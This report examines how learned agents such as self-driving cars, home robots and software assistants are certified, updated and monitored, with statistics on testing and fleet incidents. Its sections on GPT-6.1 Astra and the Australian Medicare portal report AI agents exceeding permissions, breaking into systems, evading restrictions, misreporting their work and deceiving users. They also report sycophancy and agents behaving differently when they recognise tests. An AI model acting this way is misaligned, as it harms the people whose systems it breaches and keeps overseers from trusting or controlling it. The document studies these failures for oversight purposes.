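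Even switching the system off raises a question of intent. The current text could mean that the system must start handing over control whenever the user asks. If a passenger wakes from a deep sleep and says "I'll drive", a car that obeys at once may endanger everyone in it. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council have proposed clarifying that, for some systems, the car would begin the handover only if it judges the user available to drive.

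### Home robots

ISO 13482, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2014, is the main safety standard for robots that help people in daily life. It covers mobile servant robots, such as the table robot, and robots that physically support or carry a person. Under the standard, the maker assesses the risks, removes what hazards it can through design, adds protection such as force limits, and warns users about the remaining risks. The maker can pay a certification body to check the robot, and the certificate then applies to that model in its stated use. Both the standard and certification are voluntary unless a law or a buyer requires them.

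The standard requires the maker of a robot that acts autonomously to keep the risk from incorrect decisions acceptable, by making them less likely or by limiting their consequences. The maker of the table robot, for example, would have to guard far more carefully against a misplaced pill box than a misplaced letter. But the standard predates vision-language-action models, and it has no test in which householders make requests in their own words. ISO has been working on a replacement with a wider scope, so a buyer should check which edition a certificate refers to.

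Humanoid robots are also difficult to stop safely. A two-legged robot has to keep adjusting its balance, so an emergency stop that cuts its power can make it fall on the person who pressed the button. ISO is drafting a standard for robots that must balance, ISO 25785-1, and aims to publish it in 2028. The standard concerns industrial robots, so it won't directly settle how a humanoid should behave in a home, for example when a small child is holding its leg.

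China approved its first six standards for humanoid robots in October 2026. Under Chinese law, products must meet mandatory national standards, but recommended ones generally bind a maker only if a regulation, a contract or the maker's own declaration refers to them. A buyer therefore needs to know which standard a robot meets, whether that standard is mandatory, and who tested the robot.

#### The EU Machinery Regulation

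The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 (corrected from 14 January in the original text). Companies that sell machinery in the EU must comply, wherever they are based. The regulation excludes household appliances covered by the EU's low-voltage or radio-equipment rules, so the makers of the table robot first have to work out which law applies to it.

If the Machinery Regulation applies, makers can assess many kinds of machine themselves. They need an outside examiner, called a notified body, when a system with "self-evolving" behaviour uses machine learning to perform a safety function. For example, a notified body has to examine a learned detector that slows the robot's arm near people if the detector keeps learning in customers' homes. It's less clear whether the wording covers a learned detector that developers freeze before sale.

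The makers could avoid the question by limiting the arm's speed with a range sensor and a short fixed program. But the policy would still decide where to put the medicine. That choice is not a safety function in the usual sense, so the compulsory examination would probably not cover it.

The regulation also requires that autonomous machines with self-evolving behaviour stay within their defined task and movement space, and that people can correct them at any time. The machines must record data about their software's safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. The makers can easily define a movement space for the table robot, but defining the task of a robot that attempts whatever anyone asks is much harder. "Carry out household requests" would permit almost anything, while "clear dishes from one dining table" gives an examiner something to test.

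The initial risk assessment must cover how the makers intend the machine's behaviour to evolve. A later change that the makers did not plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk can count as a substantial modification. Whoever made the change then takes on the manufacturer's duties, including a new assessment. An update that teaches the robot to use a stove should raise the question of whether it is a substantial modification, even if it changes no hardware.

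### Software assistants

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from their uses. Since August 2025, providers of these models have had to document them, give information to businesses that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models that pose a "systemic risk", a category aimed at the most capable, must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They have to reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission can demand documents or evaluate a model itself, but it doesn't approve models before release.

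The Act places heavier duties on high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants. These duties include risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and appropriate accuracy. In most such cases the provider does its own assessment. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amending law known as the Omnibus delayed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. A general coding agent would not normally be on the high-risk list, even though it could delete a customer's database.

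Under the Act, the provider of a high-risk system that continues to learn can specify expected changes in advance and include them in the original assessment. Those changes then don't require a new assessment, but other substantial changes do. This is sensible if the provider can describe the limits of the learning. "The assistant will adapt to user feedback" would be too vague, because it would also cover changes like GPT-4o's sycophancy, which thumbs-up ratings contributed to.

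The United States has no federal system for approving assistants. California requires large developers of frontier models to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and a similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has added a law on audits. An audit's value depends on its criteria, because an auditor can confirm that a developer ran every test in its safety plan without considering whether those were the right tests.

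Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, and a company can comply with it without getting approval for any particular model.

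ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI work. An auditor examines the organisation's policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and how it handles changes. The organisation can then receive a certificate, which typically lasts three years, with yearly checks. The certificate applies to the management system, not to a model, so it remains valid when the organisation releases a new version of a model that behaves quite differently.

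### Certifying the process or testing the behaviour

Regulators have good reasons to examine a maker's processes. They can't establish a very low death rate by test driving, and a fixed test loses value once developers train for it or an agent can recognise it. A management system still operates after approval, when the maker has to decide whether an update is safe.

But a company can follow its procedures and still release a bad agent. OpenAI's checks before the GPT-4o update could have satisfied an auditor working from a checklist, but none of them tested for sycophancy.

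This disagreement affects vehicle updates. In 2024 the UN forum adopted the principle that AI software updates should not significantly modify certified functions without further certification, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024). In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed certifying each maker's AI management system, which covers its data, model development, testing, change control and monitoring. An advantage, according to the Dutch presentation, is that authorities would not need to run AI tests for each product or re-approve model updates.

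The proposal would save a lot of work, especially for makers that update often, but it is risky for learned policies because further training on one situation can change behaviour in others. A maker with excellent change control might still miss such a change if its tests don't cover the affected situations. It would be safer to use the management certificate to shorten the paperwork for each update while still requiring tests of the new version.

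An authority can use even a small number of those tests to check whether a maker's much larger body of evidence is trustworthy. Suppose it repeats 30 of the maker's test scenarios, chosen at random. If the car fails 2% of such scenarios, it still has a 55% chance of passing all 30, so the sample is a poor measure of a low failure rate. But if the maker's records are wrong for 10% of the scenarios, there is a 96% chance that at least one repeat will contradict them.

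Testing whether a robot understands instructions is also affordable. An authority could compare the table robot's work with the speakers' private notes in 60 different households. A robot that misunderstands 5% of requests would have only about a 5% chance of getting all 60 right. A process audit can confirm that the maker has a procedure for handling ambiguous requests, but not whether the robot leaves Ann's plate on the table.

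### Which regimes test whether the agent understands

| Regime | What an outsider examines | Later learning or updates | Does it test whether an instruction is understood as intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | The maker's safety management, safety case and tests | Maker monitors and reports; working group still discussing thresholds for updates | No; it covers a few commands, such as switching the system on and off |
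| Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Much the same, if a country adopts it | Much the same | No |
| ISO 13482 | The robot's hazards and protective measures, if the maker seeks certification | A changed robot may need a new check | No; it covers wrong decisions only where they could cause harm |
| ISO 25785-1 | Nothing yet; ISO is still drafting it | Not settled | No test published |
| China's six humanoid standards | Depends on the standard and whether it is mandatory | Depends on the standard | Only if a particular standard includes such a test |
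| EU Machinery Regulation, from January 2027 | Self-evolving safety functions | Intended learning belongs in the risk assessment; unplanned risky changes can require a new one | No, unless the understanding is part of a safety function |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The Commission can request documents and evaluate models | Duties continue throughout the model's life | Not specifically, though an evaluator could include it |
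| EU AI Act, high-risk uses, from December 2027 | Usually nothing before release; the provider assesses itself | Changes specified in advance need no new assessment; other substantial changes do | Only where the system's stated purpose depends on it |
| Illinois audit law | The developer's compliance with the law | Depends on the scope of each audit | Not specifically |
| White House accord | Internal controls, by an external auditor; voluntary | No approval to renew | No |
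| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation's management of AI | Auditors check how the organisation handles changes, not each new model | No |

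## Releasing, updating and monitoring the agent in service

Approval covers the version of the table robot that an examiner assessed, but its makers may want to release a new version every few weeks. Each time, they need a release threshold set beforehand, a comparison with the version already in use, and a small first release. Afterwards they have to monitor the robot, investigate what goes wrong and be able to withdraw the new version quickly.

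### Setting the threshold before the results

A team that has spent months on version 5 is likely to excuse a disappointing result unless it has already written down what counts as a failure. The makers might decide to release version 5 only if it causes no severe harm in 3,000 staged trials, completes at least as many tasks safely as version 4, and exceeds its permissions no more often. Each condition has to hold separately. If version 5 completes 94% of tasks where version 4 completed 88%, but exceeds its permissions in 3% of tasks instead of 1%, a combined score would probably favour version 5 even though it fails the third condition.

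The makers also need about 770 tasks with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 3%. With 100 tasks each, they would often find "no significant worsening" even though the rate had tripled.

Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) describes one of the few published thresholds. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can plan and carry out a new attack on a well-defended target when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI's rules then require the company to have safeguards during development and to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. OpenAI judged that GPT-6.1 Terra, which operates desktop software, had reached this level, but still released it widely with the protections built for an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra.

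### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". According to the statement quoted in Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model also fell short in how it reported its work to users.

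Most of the detail comes from a *Wall Street Journal* report that other outlets relayed. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the *Journal* reported that the model sometimes continued without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. The *Journal* also reported that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than the previous version. Some coverage confused this with an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got around its internet restrictions, but OpenAI said that agent was a different model.

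Jain told the *Journal* that GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to "laziness", or stopping before a task was finished. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that it is hard to make an agent push through obstacles and still stay within its permitted scope. These aims conflict because a missing permission is also an obstacle to finishing the job. It is not known whether training for persistence caused the problem, and OpenAI said it would investigate.

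OpenAI held back a model because it was worse at staying within limits, even though it was better at finishing work. A release threshold is meant to block such models. But these accounts don't give a number for "the bar" or report how often the model crossed it, so an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI applied a threshold it had set in advance or made a judgement after seeing the results.

The missing number became more important in November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The summary of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Poor reporting was one of the two reasons for holding back GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may well have reported its work better than GPT-6.1, but without a published threshold,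 readers can't tell whether it met the old threshold or OpenAI lowered it.

The card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. Thezvi argues that similar scores may therefore hide a decline. The invented agent that breaks rules mostly when it doesn't suspect a test shows why. If its next version recognised 95% of tests instead of 90% and otherwise behaved identically, the rate that testers measure would fall by about 40%, from 0.59% to 0.35%, but users would see no improvement.

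### Comparing versions and releasing to a few users

Developers have to run the old and new versions of an agent on the same test. According to the change log of the GPT-6 Astra card, on 22 September OpenAI (2026) corrected some health scores after finding a misconfigured evaluation. It also updated some of its alignment tests and added GPT-6 Astra's results on the updated tests. Adding those results is easy to skip, but without them any change in score between agent versions could come from the change in the test.

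Average scores can also miss new faults. Suppose versions 4 and 5 of the table robot each attempt the same 1,000 scenes, and version 5 succeeds in 50 where version 4 failed but fails in 20 where version 4 succeeded. Its success rate is 3 points higher, but the makers should still watch the recordings of those 20 failures. If most involve medicine, the update has broken something the average doesn't show. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes this kind of comparison possible for software by separately testing whether a model respects warnings, whether it declines a planted opportunity to cheat, and whether it deceives users when its search tool is broken. OpenAI also says it reran attacks from earlier testing rounds to check that Astra resisted them.

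If version 5 passes, the makers can send it to 100 randomly chosen homes and leave the rest on version 4. At one task a day, the 100 homes produce 3,000 tasks in a month. With 30 tasks per home and a correlation of 0.05 between tasks in the same home, these carry only as much information as about 1,220 independent tasks, well short of the 2,995 needed to support a limit of 1 dangerous failure in 1,000. The homes still on version 4 matter as much, because if breakages rose in both groups over Christmas, the likely cause would be the season rather than the update.

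A limited release can also restrict what the agent can do. OpenAI planned to give GPT-6 Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers first and extend them later to more defenders. The table robot's makers could bar it from handling knives for the first month. This protects people more reliably than limiting the number of homes that get the robot, because even one home may have a toddler.

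### Why retraining can invalidate old evidence

Training on householders' feedback after release can change behaviour that the makers tested before release. Suppose people press "well done" after 60% of the tables that the robot leaves bare, but after only 30% of those where it leaves something behind. Training on these ratings pushes the policy towards leaving tables bare, even when that means removing a pill box. The 300 staged trials with pill boxes tested version 4, which had not been trained on these ratings. Because one set of parameters produces all of the robot's behaviour, the makers can't assume that feedback on plates will change only how the robot handles plates.

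How much of the old evidence survives depends on how much the behaviour has changed. Let p₄ and p₅ be the two versions' rates of dangerous failure, and let δ be the share of tasks in which they behave differently. Wherever they behave alike, version 5 fails only if version 4 does, so

p₅ ≤ p₄ + δ

If testing has shown that p₄ is at most 0.1% and the versions differ in 1% of tasks, the makers can claim only a limit of 1.1% for version 5. That is 11 times the limit for version 4, even though the update leaves the robot's behaviour unchanged in 99% of tasks.

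They can recover most of it by testing the tasks where the versions differ. If they stage 300 such tasks and nothing dangerous happens, the failure rate on those tasks is at most about 1%. The limit for version 5 is then 0.1% + (1% × 1%), or 0.11%, after 300 new trials instead of 3,000. Since both limits could each be wrong 5% of the time, the makers can be only 90% confident in the total.

The method depends on finding the differences between versions. No two move the arm in exactly the same way, so the makers have to define which differences count, such as moving another object, putting it elsewhere or coming closer to a person. Replaying version 4's recordings to version 5 shows where their choices first differ but not what would have happened next. δ has to be estimated from scenes like those in customers' homes, because testing in a laboratory with no medicine on its tables would make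 the update look harmless.

### Frozen models, approved changes and continual learning

There are three common ways to control changes to a learned agent.

| Approach | What stays fixed | What the test evidence covers | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | The whole policy, until the next tested release | Every robot running that version | Known faults stay in place, and homes change |
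| Pre-approved changes | The permitted kinds of change, the tests and the pass marks | Each version that passes the agreed tests | A change fits the description but has effects the tests miss |
| Continual learning | At most, the outer limits on what the agent may do | The agent as it was when tested | Each robot gradually becomes a different policy |

A frozen model is the easiest to assure because evidence about it accumulates. If a thousand homes use version 4 for a year, they all provide evidence about the same failure rate. But the maker has to control every part of the model to keep it frozen. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Governable Individuals* that suppliers increasingly run robot models on their own servers and replace them on their own schedules, so a model can change while its name stays the same. They know of no documented robotics incident caused by such a change,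 but a maker that rents its model should still have the supplier fix the version by contract.

American regulation of medical devices has the best-developed form of pre-approval. A maker submits a plan that describes future changes to its AI software, how it will test them and what could go wrong. Once the Food and Drug Administration has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application for each. For the table robot, "learn from customer ratings" would be too vague a description, but "recognise more kinds of plate, with no change in which objects it removes" would be usable, because a test can show that a change falls outside it.

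Continual learning can improve an agent's performance. Qin and colleagues cite NVIDIA's ASPIRE, an agent that writes robot skills from records of its own attempts and keeps those that pass tests. Its success rate on unfamiliar long tasks rose from 4% to 31% with no human involvement. But if 10,000 table robots each learn in their own homes, there will soon be 10,000 policies, and a clean record for one robot will be weak evidence of how another will behave.

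Qin and colleagues propose letting the agent's skills change while its authority stays fixed. A separate program compares the effects of each proposed action with a signed list of what the robot may do. The robot can learn anything that stays within the list, but extending the list requires the operator's signature. In their example, a robot may remember that a glass shelf flexes and that it should grip lower, but must not turn this into a general rule to ignore grip limits when uncertain. They disclose that they built such a system, and say its guarantee holds only if the program classifies effects correctly. Even then, it would protect against new powers more than against bad judgement, because a robot with permission to move small objects could put someone's pills in the bin without any new authority.

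Delgrange discusses safe policy improvement, a test for policy updates. The agent keeps a set of models of the world that fit its data so far, and accepts an update only if it improves on the old policy in all of them. Existing methods need a lot of data and work only on small problems. For now, the makers would do better to collect feedback from homes, train on it centrally, and freeze and test the resulting policy before releasing it. The robot learns more slowly this way, but the policy used in people's homes has been tested.

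What to repeat depends on the change:

| Change | Evidence that may still hold | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A lower speed limit in the monitor | Most tests of the policy's choices | The proof about the monitor, braking tests, and whole tasks, since more interruptions may leave jobs half done |
| New standing instructions in the prompt | The monitor proof and braking tests | Speakers' private notes, different wordings, and every hazard that depends on judgement |
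| Training on new feedback | The monitor proof and braking tests | A fresh human check of the reward model, all old hazard scenes, unseen ones, and the failure count |
| A smaller copy of the same model | The monitor proof, if the program and its timing are unchanged | Every test of the policy, and reaction times |
| A new camera or gripper | Little that involves sensing or handling | Sensor, braking and policy tests, with the heaviest load |
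| Permission to use the stove | Results for old tasks, if the policy is unchanged | A new hazard analysis, new safety claims and tests for each |

### What fleet statistics can detect

Once thousands of robots are in use, the makers can count incidents and look for a rise. The counts are less informative than they seem when incidents are rare. If the makers expect λ incidents a month and the incidents are independent, the chance of exactly k is

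P(k) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

Suppose that three serious incidents a month would be consistent with the safety case, and the makers decide to investigate if they see seven or more. Adding up the probabilities from seven upwards gives:

| True rate | Expected incidents in a month | Chance of seven or more |
|---|---|---|
| As expected | 3 | 3% |
| Doubled | 6 | 39% |
| Tripled | 9 | 79% |

An alarm at seven is therefore good evidence of a change, but a month without an alarm is only weak evidence that the robot is still the same. If an update doubles the danger, the makers will probably miss it in the first month, and they have a 22% chance of still missing it after three. Over a year of monthly checks, a robot that hasn't changed has a 34% chance of setting off at least one false alarm.

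With four times as many robots, the makers would expect 12 incidents a month and could set the alarm at 19. The false-alarm rate would stay near 4%, and the chance of detecting a doubling of the incident rate within a month would rise to 87%. But four times as many households would be exposed to the fault.

It is better to count a more common event that precedes the harm. If the monitor normally slows the arm 300 times a month across the fleet, a rise to 360 would be only 20% but hard to explain by chance. The makers still have to check that these interventions track injuries, because a new version might trigger the monitor less and spill more tea. They also have to watch for changes in how people report incidents. If households report one incident in ten, a more convenient button in the app could double the count with no change in the robots. The makers should report the number of tasks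 and the mix of requests with every count, since a fleet that does twice as much work should have twice as many incidents.

### Waymo's crash record and the school buses

Waymo has the most extensive published safety record of any learned agent discussed here. In a peer-reviewed 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo examined 56.7 million miles that its cars had driven without a human driver through January 2025. Their human-driver benchmark used police-reported crashes and official mileage, matched by vehicle type, road type and area.

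The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer of these with a reported injury (95% interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer in which an airbag deployed (95% interval 76% to 98%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly rarer. Waymo was not significantly worse in any of the 11 crash types studied. The paper also reports fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, but this result is based on very few crashes.

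Chance can't plausibly explain differences that large, but the comparison has weaknesses. Waymo's own staff did it, although they took the crashes from reports that US law requires the company to file. The human rate depends partly on an estimate of unreported injury crashes. The human average also includes drunk drivers and people in old cars, so it is a lower standard than the competent and careful driver in the UN rules.

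Two limits matter more for assurance. First, at the 2013 American death rate, human drivers would have had about 0.6 deaths over 56.7 million miles, so the record is too short to show whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people. Second, Waymo changed its software repeatedly during those miles, so the result covers a series of versions. It is useful evidence about Waymo's way of working but doesn't apply directly to the version on the road today. Waymo has since published figures for many more miles on its own website, and the same caution applies to them.

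In the autumn of 2025, it emerged that Waymo cars had been illegally passing school buses, a fault that crash rates would not have revealed. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights because children may be crossing. By the beginning of December, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 violations that school year, all recorded by cameras on its buses. Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars that month to correct their software, which it had already updated remotely. The district reported more violations after the update, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation in January 2026.

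Nobody had reported an injury, so these 19 events added nothing to Waymo's crash statistics. If each illegal pass had a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting a child, 19 passes would produce about 0.002 expected collisions, too few for any crash count to detect against the benefit at intersections. A company's cars can drive more safely than people on average and still break a rule that protects children. To find this kind of fault, the company has to count violations of each important requirement, even when nobody is hurt, and take reports from outsiders such as bus drivers seriously. The violations after the update also show why a fix needs its own test, with real buses at real stops, before the company reports it as complete.

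### An Australian health portal, June to September 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. The agent was an experimental model for internal use and ran without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. It was supposed to use published figures, but according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), it found a way into non-public parts of the portal, ran commands and retrieved internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read any patient's records.

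Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timing from documents tabled in the Australian parliament:

| Event | Date in Australia | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | – |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | By 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI emails the agency that runs the portal | 10 September | At least 29 days |
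| Agency staff see the email | 11 September | About 36 hours |
| They confirm the vulnerability | 15 September | 4 days |
| The prime minister's office and national cyber officials learn of it | 19 September | 4 days |

The longest delay was in detection. OpenAI discovered the intrusion only because its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July led it to review older records covering billions of runs. *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (Forlini, 2026) describes it as the latest incident that OpenAI took months to discover. The agency also seems to have learned of it only from OpenAI. The same review found that models had gone too far on other Australian sites. One used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health reporting system, and TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* adds that another extracted hidden database details from a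 fire-history service. A search for one incident should therefore extend to others with the same pattern. In this case, the pattern is an agent that can't find a published figure and looks for another way to access it.

Detection can be much faster. Mint reports that in the incident of 20 September, monitoring alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. An automatic pause could have shortened that delay. One quick alert doesn't show how many incidents the monitoring misses.

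The delay in reporting resulted from OpenAI's choices and organisation. OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Checking first has some merit, because a false alarm wastes the recipient's time. But the portal stayed vulnerable for those four weeks, and the agency needed only a few days to confirm the problem once it had the email, which OpenAI had sent to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and accepted that it should have handled its response better.

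The notice was also inaccurate, even after four weeks of checking. The email of 10 September said that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to credentials, such as passwords or keys. IT-Online reports that by 28 September OpenAI was listing credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An agency that relied on the email might have seen no need to replace its credentials.

A developer should therefore send a short preliminary warning within a day or two of finding an intrusion, mark what it hasn't confirmed, and correct the warning as the investigation proceeds. The developer needs a named contact and a telephone number at the receiving organization, not just an address. Legal reporting duties set a minimum, but many concern products in service, and this agent was never on sale. Monitoring has to begin with the first training run that gives an agent access to the outside world. Bloomberg's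 *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI later cut off internet access before it resumed training its most capable models, which removes the danger without depending on anyone to notice it.

### Investigation, rollback and withdrawal

When the table robot hurts someone, the makers first need to save the software version, the request, the sensor recordings, the planned and actual movements, and any action the monitor took. The robot should store these automatically, because an update or a restart can erase them. Investigators can then replay the scene and change one thing at a time, as testers do before release. They should also search the rest of the fleet's records for similar near misses before concluding that the event was a one-off.

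If the fault came with an update, the quickest remedy is to go back to the previous version. OpenAI took about a day to do this with GPT-4o. A rollback works only if the makers have kept the old version, know that it runs on the current hardware and have practised the change. It may leave some of the update's effects in place. If version 5 stored a note in the robot's memory that the pill box belongs in the drawer, version 4 will read the same note. Version 4 may also lack a security fix or have the same fault.

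In that case the makers have to withdraw an ability or the whole product. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating when children get on and off buses, but Waymo kept its cars on the road. Stopping at those times would have removed the danger without waiting for better software. The table robot's makers could switch off knife handling in every home and leave the rest of its work unchanged.

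The makers should decide in advance which events call for stopping a task on every robot, and who can order this at night or at a weekend. They can collect a month of statistics before acting on a rise in slightly tilted mugs. But if one robot throws away someone's loose tablets with a napkin, every other robot running the same policy may do the same at the next dinner, so the makers should stop all of them from clearing napkins that evening.
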